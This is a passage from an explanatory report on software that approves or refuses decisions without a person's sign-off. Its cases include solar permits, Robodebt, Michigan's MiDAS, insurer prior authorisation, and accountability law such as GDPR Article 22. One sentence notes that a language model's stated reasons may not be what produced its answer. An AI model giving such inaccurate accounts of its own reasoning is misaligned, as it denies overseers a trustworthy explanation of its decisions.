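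Planted flaws may also be easier to recognise than real ones. A screener can learn what the software's pictures look like, and a manager may notice that a supplier she has never heard of has no website. Genuine past mistakes make better tests than invented ones, but they can't represent a kind of mistake that nobody has discovered yet. Small tests are also imprecise. A manager who catches 27 of 30 planted flaws scores 90%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 73% to 98%.

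Planting flaws can't measure the influence that the Anthropic trial found, because neither option in that trial was a flaw. To measure it for judgement calls, a company could hide the system's recommendation on a random tenth of its files. Suppose the system recommends approving 1,000 suppliers, and managers approve 95% of those where they see the recommendation and 70% of those where they don't. That would mean about a quarter of the approvals made with the recommendation visible depended on seeing it, though it wouldn't show which set of decisions was right.

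## What has happened where systems already approve?

Some public bodies already let software make decisions without a person signing off, with very different results. An American system for solar permits cut a typical review from seven days to none, with no clear rise in faults. A Michigan system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud made about 34,000 false findings. Both systems applied fixed rules rather than using a language model, so the type of software can't explain the difference. It is more useful to compare what each system decided, which cases it left to people, who could step in, and what anyone measured.

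### Rooftop solar permits

An American household that wants solar panels normally needs a permit from its city or county, whose staff check the design against the building and electrical codes. SolarAPP+ automates this check. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) developed it with the solar industry and building-safety officials, and launched it in 2021. An installer enters the specifications, and a rule engine compares them with the codes. If the design complies, the software approves it immediately.

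SolarAPP+ has a narrow scope. It handles most rooftop panels on existing houses, with or without a battery. It excludes ground-mounted panels, apartment blocks, commercial sites, solar farms and systems held down by weights, which go through the local authority's ordinary process.

The approval also covers only the design. An inspector still visits the finished installation, because SolarAPP+ supplies a checklist and a plan but doesn't change the inspection process of the local authority (the AHJ). The software doesn't require a site plan, so it can't verify that the panels leave firefighters a path across the roof. Instead, the contractor promises to follow the code and the inspector checks, according to SolarAPP+'s *How is the location of the solar system identified to confirm adherence*. The terms of use make the contractor liable for compliance, according to SolarAPP+'s *What is the AHJ's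 liability should something go wrong with an installation*.

*SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* (Cook, Akar and colleagues, 2024) compared these permits with ordinary ones. For panels without a battery, the median review took seven business days in the ordinary process and zero with SolarAPP+. About 13% of ordinary permits took more than 30 business days, compared with fewer than 1% of SolarAPP+ permits.

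The estimates of staff time saved are rougher. Cook and colleagues estimate a saving of about 15,400 hours for 18,906 permits, assuming that each manual review takes 25 to 60 minutes. NLR's *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026), from the same laboratory under its new name, estimates 18,400 hours for 37,393 permits. The implied saving per permit falls from 49 minutes in the first year to 30 in the second, so the totals are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

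Whole projects also finished sooner. The median time from application to passed inspection was 33 business days with SolarAPP+ and 47.5 without. That difference is larger than expected, since removing a seven-day review should save about seven days. Some of the extra saving may come from applicants who had to correct and resubmit their plans, which the seven-day figure leaves out. But the installers who chose SolarAPP+ may also have been quicker at everything else. Cook and colleagues raise that possibility and call their figures approximate because they didn't control for differences between the two groups.

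The same problem affects the inspection results, which have changed direction over the years. In NREL's 2021 data, SolarAPP+ projects failed 17% of inspections and ordinary projects failed 27%, a difference NREL did not consider significant. In 2022, SolarAPP+ projects failed about 29% less often. In 2023, 35% of SolarAPP+ projects failed at least one inspection, compared with 29% of ordinary ones. Phoenix accounts for most of that reversal. Without it, the rates were 23% for SolarAPP+ projects and 26% for ordinary ones.

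One city can create a gap in the overall failure rates because the two groups of projects are spread differently across cities. Suppose inspectors in a strict city fail 50% of projects and inspectors in a lenient city fail 20%, regardless of how the projects got their permits. If 60% of the automatic permits but only 20% of the ordinary ones are in the strict city, the overall failure rates are 38% and 26%, even though the software has no effect on whether a project fails. Phoenix differs from this example because SolarAPP+ projects failed more often than ordinary ones within the city too.

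In 78% of the SolarAPP+ inspection failures with a known cause, the installer had not built the system to code. An official who read the plans beforehand couldn't have prevented most of those. About 17% involved a mismatch with the approved plan or a missing checklist, and 13% involved scheduling problems, such as nobody being at home. Inspection failures therefore mostly reflect workmanship and are a poor measure of false approvals, meaning designs that get a permit despite breaking the code.

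### Villas in Dubai, checklists in Norway

Dubai is attempting something harder, a system that would issue permits for all private and investment villas without human intervention. Its municipality announced the system in August 2026, as Saseendran reports in *Dubai to cut building permit processing times from days to minutes*. An AI agent would read the drawings and documents, then check the plot, architecture, structure, and electrical, plumbing and mechanical systems against the Dubai Building Code. People would review only exceptional cases.

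A solar installer types the facts into a form, but Dubai's agent has to find them in drawings, a task models did poorly on in the construction tests described earlier. Mistakes can also do more harm, because a mistake about structural safety can bring down a house.

The municipality planned three phases over 26 weeks: building and testing the agent, a pilot with selected engineering firms, and a full launch. The pilot has not yet started. Pereira's *How AI replaces the plan checker in Dubai villa permits* reports that a municipal engineer said in December 2026 that "we are issuing the permits in minutes" and that AI was replacing the engineer. But the same article puts the start of the pilot in the first quarter of 2027. If the 26 weeks began with the announcement, the full launch was due in early February, which now looks unlikely. There are no error rates to report.

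The municipality treats larger buildings differently. In Al Bayan's *دبي تسرّع رحلة البناء.. مراجعة ذكية للمخططات وتقليص زمن الإجراءات* (2026), Mariam Al Muhairi, who runs the municipality's permits agency, described AI as support for engineers and said technical teams handle verification and approval. She was referring mainly to towers and other major projects. Many floors of a tower are identical, so software could compare those while engineers concentrate on the floors that differ. In August she had praised the automatic villa permits as a redesign of the service. The two statements are consistent if the municipality intends to treat villas differently from all larger buildings.

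Any claim about speed also needs a fair baseline. *Dubai villa building permits for Emiratis now take five working days* (Khalil, 2026) reports that a separate self-licensing scheme has already cut the wait for Emiratis' villa permits from eight days to five and raised the approval rate to 81.59%. The higher approval rate could be due to better applications or laxer checks, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

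In Norway, one proposal would make automatic approval depend on the state of the application as well as the type of building. Tu.no's *Byggesak på 15 dager* (2026), an opinion piece by Caroline Nesland of the software vendor Sikri, recommends automatic decisions where the rules are unambiguous and the application is complete. The national building authority already maintains checklists that follow the regulations. The software could approve an application that passed every item, and would send one that failed any item to a case officer rather than refuse it.

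Nesland doesn't want AI to make any of the decisions. It would read and summarise the more complicated applications, and the case officer could see and override everything it contributed. The automatic decisions would come from the checklist, which is a rule engine. She argues that being right on average isn't enough for a public authority, because each applicant can demand an explanation and appeal.

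The article, a vendor's opinion piece, cites the city of Stavanger, where the average processing time fell from more than 30 days in 2020 to 15.8 days in 2025. That is an improvement, but the article doesn't separate the effect of automation from other changes over those five years. It also doesn't give error figures or the number of permits issued without a case officer. It explains clearly where to draw the line, but it is weak evidence of how well that line works.

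### Nuclear licences and English planning applications

Other authorities use AI in the review but make the decision themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the most striking example because its reviews are so long. Its deputy chief AI officer, Basia Sall, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening them (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

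Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Commission still holds the authority to license. Its members vote on permits for new power reactors and delegate many lesser approvals to senior staff. AI's share of the months saved is also hard to determine, because in May 2025 the president ordered the Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, which gave its staff another strong reason to hurry.

In England, the government has tested a prototype with three councils, Barnet, Camden and Dorset, on householders' applications for home extensions and loft conversions. The prototype sorts and summarises the applications and gives the planning officer an initial assessment, according to Eichler (2026), in *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled*. The officer makes the decision. The government hopes to cut the average time from eight weeks to four but has not yet done so. A second tool, Extract,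 turns old planning maps and documents into usable data and is open to every council.

Extract helps officers find old maps faster, so they are better informed but still make the decision themselves. The initial assessment could influence the decision, because officers would see the software's view on matters of judgement, such as whether an extension takes too much light from the neighbours, before forming their own. In the Anthropic trial, professionals in that position usually went along with their agent. England could test whether its officers do the same by hiding the assessment on a random share of applications, which would be easier now, with three councils, than after a national launch.

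### Health insurers: software may approve, clinicians must refuse

American health insurers require doctors to get permission, called prior authorisation, before providing many treatments. The insurer compares the request with its criteria for medical necessity while the patient waits. Lawmakers and companies have separated automatic approval from automatic refusal more clearly here than in any other field.

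Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover about half of Americans on Medicare, require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a request before the plan refuses it as medically unnecessary. In 2024 the federal agency in charge told these plans that an algorithm may assist, but that the decision must be based on the individual patient's circumstances. Since January 2025, California has allowed only licensed professionals to refuse, delay or modify care on medical grounds. If the law covered only refusals, an insurer could leave a request unanswered and truthfully claim that no software had refused it. In September 2025 Texas banned automated systems from making refusals on medical grounds, even in part, and Arizona has required a doctor to review each such refusal since July 2026.

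The industry has accepted the same division. In June 2025, about 50 insurers pledged through their trade associations that by 2027 they would answer in real time at least 80% of electronic requests that were approvable and came with the necessary records. They also pledged that medical professionals would continue to review every request that, for clinical reasons, the insurer did not approve.

Traditional Medicare, which had required little prior authorisation, began a trial called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected treatments that the government considers prone to waste, such as certain nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. Only a clinician can refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money their reviews save, which gives them a reason to favour refusals.

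The division makes sense as far as the first harm goes. A false refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a false approval usually costs the insurer money. A false approval can also harm the patient, who may undergo an operation that does no good.

A rule that only clinicians may refuse requests doesn't ensure that they review them carefully, however, as Cigna's 1.2-second signatures showed. Sorting the requests first can also make clinicians suspicious of the ones they receive. Suppose an insurer gets 1,000 requests and should approve 900. Its software approves 800 and sends the other 200 to clinicians, who should approve 100 of them. If the clinicians are suspicious of all 200 and refuse 160, including the 100 that deserve refusal, they wrongly refuse treatment to 60 patients. The insurer has still complied with the rule, because clinicians made every refusal.

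The available figures suggest that false refusals are common even with clinicians involved. The inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of prior-authorisation refusals by Medicare Advantage plans from June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The health-policy organisation KFF found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of such refusals in 2023, and that the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. Appealed cases are probably stronger than average, so the reversal rate doesn't apply to the other 88.3%, which nobody reconsidered.

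A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its process. The timing suggests automation may have contributed, but the company also changed who handled these requests during the same period.

Better data on this should be easy to get. Since 2026, federal rules have required many insurers to publish how many requests they approve and refuse, how long decisions take and how often appeals succeed. But insurers don't have to separate the requests that software approved from those a person handled. Without that breakdown, an outsider can't tell whether faster approvals came with more careful refusals or with fewer people to make them.

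### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

The best-documented failure is Robodebt, an Australian system that demanded money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Its official name was the Online Compliance Intervention. The federal government tried the method in 2015, automated it in 2016 and stopped relying on it in late 2019.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. If the two didn't match, the person got a letter asking for an explanation. If no satisfactory evidence arrived, the system treated the average as actual income and calculated a debt.

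Suppose a student works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income, the system sends a demand for A$6,500 to someone who reported everything correctly.

Before Robodebt, officials treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask the employer for payslips. Robodebt left that work to the recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from several years earlier. The department went from investigating about 20,000 cases a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week by late 2016.

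The government's defence relied on a misleading error rate. In early 2017 it acknowledged that about one in five people who got a letter owed nothing, and presented this as the process working properly. The other four in five included people who had never replied and whose debts were based on the average. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the system's fairness and usability but accepted that its debts were accurate given the information the department held. The arithmetic was correct, but the department lacked the information it needed to work out what people owed.

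In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. By that standard, every debt based only on averaging was invalid. According to a 2021 judgment, the government had raised about A$1.76 billion in such debts against some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in a settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

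In July 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the families of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow this use of averages. More testing of the software wouldn't have helped, because it did what its designers intended. The problem was using an average in place of a fortnight's actual pay, and the people who questioned this didn't prevail.

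### MiDAS: fraud by default

Michigan had made a similar mistake three years earlier. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which searched for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. According to claimants who later sued, it spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks of that quarter, so someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been working while claiming.

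A discrepancy triggered an online questionnaire that in effect asked claimants whether they had deliberately given false information. Claimants had ten days to respond. Many never saw the questionnaire because they had found work and had long since stopped using their online accounts. The lawsuit alleged that the system then automatically recorded a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

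Even a real discrepancy doesn't show fraud, which requires intent. A claimant may have misread a form, or the employer may have reported the wrong dates. MiDAS had no information about intent, so its rules treated a claimant's failure to respond as evidence of it.

The agency stopped making these findings without human review in 2015 and later went back over 62,784 of them:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
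|---|---:|---:|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

People often quote a figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 fully automatic findings.

In the second row, findings that a person had touched were about half as likely to be wrong, but an error rate of 44% is still appalling for accusations of fraud. We can't credit the staff with the whole improvement, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. They also began with the same discrepancies, which presumably made them suspicious. A company that adds a reviewer to a system built on a false premise may get a similar result.

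Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their rights under the state constitution, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. By then, some people had already gone bankrupt or lost their homes.

### What separates the permits from the debts

The worst errors of Robodebt and MiDAS came from processing closer to a spreadsheet than to AI, although newspapers have described both systems as warnings about AI. A person doing the same calculations by hand would have made the same mistakes more slowly. SolarAPP+ also applies a set of rules, and it would make bad decisions too if it used a guess for the size of the roof.

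| | SolarAPP+ | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact that settles the case | Specifications of this installation | Income in each fortnight | Whether the claimant meant to deceive |
| What the system used | The installer's entries | Annual income divided by 26 | A discrepancy and a questionnaire |
| If the person does nothing | No permit | A debt | A finding of fraud |
| Next check by a person | Inspection of every installation | When somebody objected | When somebody appealed |

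The difference in the third row, how each system treats a missing fact, probably did the most damage. A missing fact stops a solar application, which then waits for the installer or goes to a local official. In the two benefit systems, a missing fact counted against the person, so the results were most confident where there was the least evidence. People who had moved, fallen ill or never seen the letter were also the most likely not to reply.

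Installers who apply for a permit also know that they have applied, understand the technical terms and can correct an entry the same afternoon. Benefit recipients had to reconstruct their work histories for an agency that had already set an amount. When such a process goes wrong on a large scale, appeals also pile up. They are therefore a poor replacement for the inspection in the last row, which happens whether or not anyone complains.

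The evidence that automatic approvals are safer than automatic penalties is lopsided, because mistaken penalties are more likely to come to light. People who received a false debt complained, sued and eventually got a royal commission. False approvals seldom lead to an appeal, and a patient whose unnecessary scan was approved may never find out that it was unnecessary. Automatic approvals could therefore have a substantial error rate without causing a scandal. NREL also developed the system that it evaluated, and nobody randomly assigned applications to SolarAPP+ or to ordinary review. The surveys discussed earlier did not test approval without a reviewer for software changes, where it is technically easiest.

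For solar permits, a local authority could fill much of the gap with little staff time. Officials could review by hand a random sample of 1,000 designs that SolarAPP+ approved in 2024, without seeing the inspection results. At 25 to 60 minutes each, this would take about 420 to 1,000 hours, compared with the 18,400 hours that the system is supposed to have saved that year. The review would give the first direct estimate of how many designs should not have received a permit.

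## Who answers for an approval that no person signed?

Nobody signed the individual Robodebt demands, but investigators still found people to hold responsible. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The finding came eight years after the government automated the scheme, and the commission had no power to punish those who had already left.

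An unsigned decision can therefore have people who answer for it. Who they are, and what they answer for, depends on what "accountable" means.

### Explaining, paying and preventing

Being accountable for a decision can mean having to explain it, having to bear its consequences, or having had the power to prevent it. Suppose a system approves a payroll supplier that later leaks employees' bank details. An engineer can explain the approval from the system's records, and the company pays compensation. The committee that wrote the system's mandate could have prevented the leak by requiring a security test of every supplier.

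A signature is supposed to show that one person can explain the approval, could have refused it, and can be held accountable for it. A manager who has studied the file meets all three conditions. If she signed forty files that day, she may still lose her job over one of them, but she can't explain much about it and had little chance of preventing a bad approval.

### The argument that machines must not decide

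A slide attributed to a 1979 IBM training course says that a computer can't be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. Luis Branco similarly wrote in the project managers' discussion that nobody can delegate accountability to a system.

A program mostly can't answer for an approval. It can't pay compensation, and switching it off punishes only the company that needs it. It can block a purchase, but it doesn't choose to in the way that earns a person blame. Explaining the decision is the part of answering for it that a program does best. A rule engine can print the rule and the figures it used, although a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

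Even if Branco is right that accountability stays with people, a company can still delegate the decision, because whoever decides a case need not be the one who answers for it. Organisations separate the two all the time. Employers answer for mistakes their staff make at work. A bank whose cash machine pays out the wrong amount has to correct the customer's account, though no employee approves withdrawals one by one.

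The argument does support a weaker rule, that no machine should decide unless some person or organisation answers for the result. Holding only the organisation responsible may not be enough, because its shareholders pay the fines, while the executive who set a reckless threshold may have been promoted for speeding up approvals.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that someone always deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator answers for what it does, because she could learn from the manual how to control it. Otherwise, the manufacturer answers. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

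A machine that keeps learning after delivery fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting. No operator gave that command, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. If people deserve blame only for what they could control, then nobody is to blame for the delay.

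The responsibility gap affects less of the software at gates than one might expect. Matthias sees little difficulty with programs whose rules people can inspect and correct, which include rule engines. Robodebt and MiDAS left no such gap, since anyone who read their rules could see what they would do. A language-model agent comes closer to creating one, because nobody can tell from its parameters how it will interpret "adequate support", even if its vendor stopped training it before delivery.

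Matthias considers having an expert verify every output and take responsibility for it, but rejects this because the machines in question are meant for places without experts, such as a rural clinic with no pathologist. Most companies, however, have reviewers and automate to save them time. If such a company leaves nobody in control of an approval, it has chosen to do so.

Matthias also dismisses error rates, which seems too hasty. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out a mistake, so Matthias thinks it can't settle who is responsible for one. But suppose tests show one wrong approval in 200, and a director lets the system approve 10,000 requests a year. She can't know which approvals will be wrong, but she can expect about 50 and could have declined to accept them. She is responsible for taking that risk, even though she never saw the files.

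The remaining gap is responsibility for errors nobody could reasonably have foreseen, such as a new kind of forged certificate that gets past the system for a month. Matthias observes that societies share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through taxes and insurance. A company could similarly promise to compensate people its approvals harm, without making them prove that anyone was careless.

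### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite problem, in which someone is blamed, but it is the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off backup pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and the reading operators used instead was wrong. Managers had also put off repairs and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

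In another case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software misidentified her, and the car's original automatic braking was off while the software was in control. The safety driver had been looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

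Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had already traced the fault by the time the accidents became widely known. The general pattern has some experimental support. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) reports that result from asking people to judge hypothetical crashes.

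Readers who worry about Matthias's responsibility gap will want a person to sign at every gate, so that somebody answers for each approval. But Elish's cases suggest that this person may simply take the blame for a workload, a summary screen and a threshold that other people chose.

Both arguments rest on the principle that blame should follow control. Adding a signature therefore solves the problem of having nobody to blame only if the signer has the information, time and authority to refuse. Otherwise, the company blames someone who did not control the decision.

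### Does a name on the form make people careful?

Defenders of the signature also argue that people take more care when their name is attached. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested something close to this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), a follow-up to their cockpit study. Students told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who were not. But in an earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, perhaps because careful people feel more accountable.

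In their 1999 review of this research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability improve thinking. Accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will have to explain how they reached the decision to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to agree with it. If they learn only afterwards that they must justify themselves, they mostly defend what they have already done.

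A typical approval screen meets few of these conditions. The manager knows which answer the company's system favours, and nobody asks her to explain an approval unless it goes wrong. The evidence on human sign-off showed that signers in this position miss many of the system's mistakes.

The signature itself may add little. A 2012 paper reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top rather than at the bottom. In 2020 the same researchers, working with others, failed to reproduce the effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after outside researchers found evidence of fabricated data. The research mainly concerned where people sign, not whether they sign, but the episode is a reason not to assume that signing changes behaviour. Expecting to be questioned seems to matter more, and a company can question the person who wrote the approval rule just as well as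 the person who signs.

### The engineer's seal

In the United States, a licensed engineer must seal the plans for many kinds of structure. The seal is a signature on a particular design, and it means that the engineer prepared it or was in "responsible charge" of it, with real direction and control.

Engineers can lose their licences for treating a seal as a formality. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people, because a changed connection could not carry the load. Missouri's licensing board later revoked the licences of the project engineer and of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings. Gillum had left the detailed review to others, but the board held that the seal made him responsible.

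The profession has applied the same standard to AI. In Case 24-2, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered an engineer who used AI drafting tools to produce design documents and reviewed them only at a high level. The board accepted the use of AI but found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge.

An engineer who seals a design has control over the approval she answers for, provided she can take as long as she needs and refuse to seal. Giving her that time is expensive. If AI lets a firm produce ten times as many designs, the firm needs roughly ten times as many hours of proper review, or its engineers will start to seal drawings they haven't checked.

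### Executives who certify a process

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must declare that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the controls meant to keep the figures right. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

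A chief executive who certifies a company's accounts does not check every invoice behind them. The certificate covers the process that produced the accounts, so American law already accepts that one person can answer for millions of entries without approving each one.

Its weakness is the phrase "to their knowledge", because executives who answer only for what they know have a reason not to find out more. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs admitted taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

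### The Senior Managers Regime

Britain tried to remove that excuse for financial firms after the 2008 crisis. Its Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) explains. A manager who didn't know about a problem may still be at fault for not checking.

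A failed go-live decision led to one of the regime's few penalties. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not ensuring that the bank obtained enough assurance of its supplier's readiness. The supplier ran the system, but Abarca had the power to demand better evidence before the switch.

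Regulators intend to apply the existing regime to AI. In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). David Geale, an FCA official, had earlier said that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI, according to a January 2026 parliamentary report quoted by Aveni, a software vendor.

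It is less clear what they must do to discharge that responsibility. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July 2026, concluded that the regime still works well where AI assists people. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent wanted to change the regime's accountability model. According to Aveni's summary, the regime comes under strain once people only approve or observe what AI does, because meaningful human control is then hard to prove. If so, a bank can't prove that control just by keeping a human approver.

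*The Mills Review*, an account by the law firm CMS, calls the meaning of "reasonable steps" for senior managers an open question. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) reports that in October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice that cover governance and accountability. The lawyer David Rundle complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

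The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a case in which a senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. 95% of customers get the same result as before, only sooner, but the other 5% suffer serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable but considers the matter arguable.

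Much would depend on what she did after the launch. If the tool handles 2,000 customers a week, it harms about 100 in the first week. If she has staff check 200 random cases, she should see about ten failures and can stop the tool within days, but if she waits for complaints, the tool may harm thousands before she acts. The Mills Review likewise recommends that firms monitor outcomes continuously and track "drift, degradation and outliers", in HSF Kramer's summary, instead of relying on a test before launch.

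### Signing each case or owning the rule

When no one signs an automatic approval, a company can still make someone accountable for it by appointing a rule owner. This named person answers for the rule, the mandate and the error rate.

The system's owner can see a pattern of errors that a single signatory can't. Suppose she has accepted an error rate of one wrong approval in 200, and her staff re-examine 600 approved files chosen at random. They should find about three mistakes. If they find nine, which would happen by chance less than once in 200 such checks, she should narrow the system's mandate or stop it until someone finds the cause. If nine different managers had each signed one of those nine files, each would know of at most one mistake and could put it down to bad luck.

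The best objection to relying on signatories is that they answer for conditions they didn't set. A manager can read a file more carefully, but she usually can't halve her workload or change what the summary leaves out. The same objection applies to an engineer's seal unless the engineer controls the work.

The best objection to holding the rule's owner responsible is that nobody answers for the individual case. Suppose the company expected 50 wrong approvals this year and made 48. The owner has stayed within the expected number, but an employee whose bank details leaked through one of the 48 wrongly approved suppliers learns only that the company expected some errors. No one considered whether that particular supplier was safe. The company can partly meet this objection by giving someone the authority to reopen the case and explain what went wrong, and the law sometimes gives people the right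 to have a person do this. But that person acts only after the harm, which a careful signatory might have prevented.

Ownership can also become a formality, like a hurried signature. An executive who owns 60 rules, sees one summary a quarter and can't switch off the vendor's software takes the blame for decisions she has little control over. A company can check for this by asking whether she could stop the system today, and whether she gets the error figures from someone who doesn't depend on the system's success.

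Rule owners often change jobs before anyone discovers a mistake. The company therefore needs a record of who owned each rule, when they owned it, and what they knew about its errors. It may also need a contract that lets it reclaim a bonus after an owner leaves, because otherwise the owner can keep the bonus for faster approvals and leave a successor to explain them.

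## What does the law require?

The law on automated decisions does not cover most gates inside a company. In Europe that law protects individuals, so a company needs no permission under it to let a rule engine choose a payroll supplier or cancel a product. Contracts, safety law or financial regulation may still require a person's approval, depending on the industry.

The main rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on a person or affects them about as seriously. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) says that refusing a social benefit or cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The regulation's own examples of automated decisions are refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention.

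Article 22 therefore covers gates on hiring, credit, benefits and many licences. It can also cover gates that look purely commercial. For example, a freelance bookkeeper who loses a contract may have some protection, though a limited company that bids for the same work has none. If software cancels a product and 50 people lose their jobs, Article 22 doesn't apply to the cancellation, because that decision is about the product. It does apply if software then chooses which 50 people lose their jobs.

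Article 22 of the GDPR treats approvals and refusals alike, unlike the rules for American health insurers. Guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2017 count both granting and refusing a benefit as legal effects.

### A credit score can be the decision

Article 22 gives people a "right" not to be subject to automated decisions, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let people give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits.

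The CJEU gave that reading in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how it had assessed her, SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

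If the court had accepted that argument, nobody would have had to give her a full explanation. The agency would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculates a score. The court therefore held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself the automated decision. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

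A firm that only sells scores may therefore be making automated decisions, even though it never approves or refuses anybody. The judgment applies less clearly to a company that calculates the scores it uses, because the court relied partly on the agency and the lender being separate companies. In that situation, the case is more likely to depend on whether the company's own staff take a real part in the decision.

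It is also hard to measure whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score. The court knew only that low scores nearly always led to refusals, which could happen because staff simply follow the score or because they read each file and reach the same answer. A lender could find out which by hiding the score from staff on a random sample of files, and a company can do the same with its system's recommendations.

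### The Uber fine and the proposed changes

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about those decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* from the EDPB, the board of EU data-protection authorities. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and blocked others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings.

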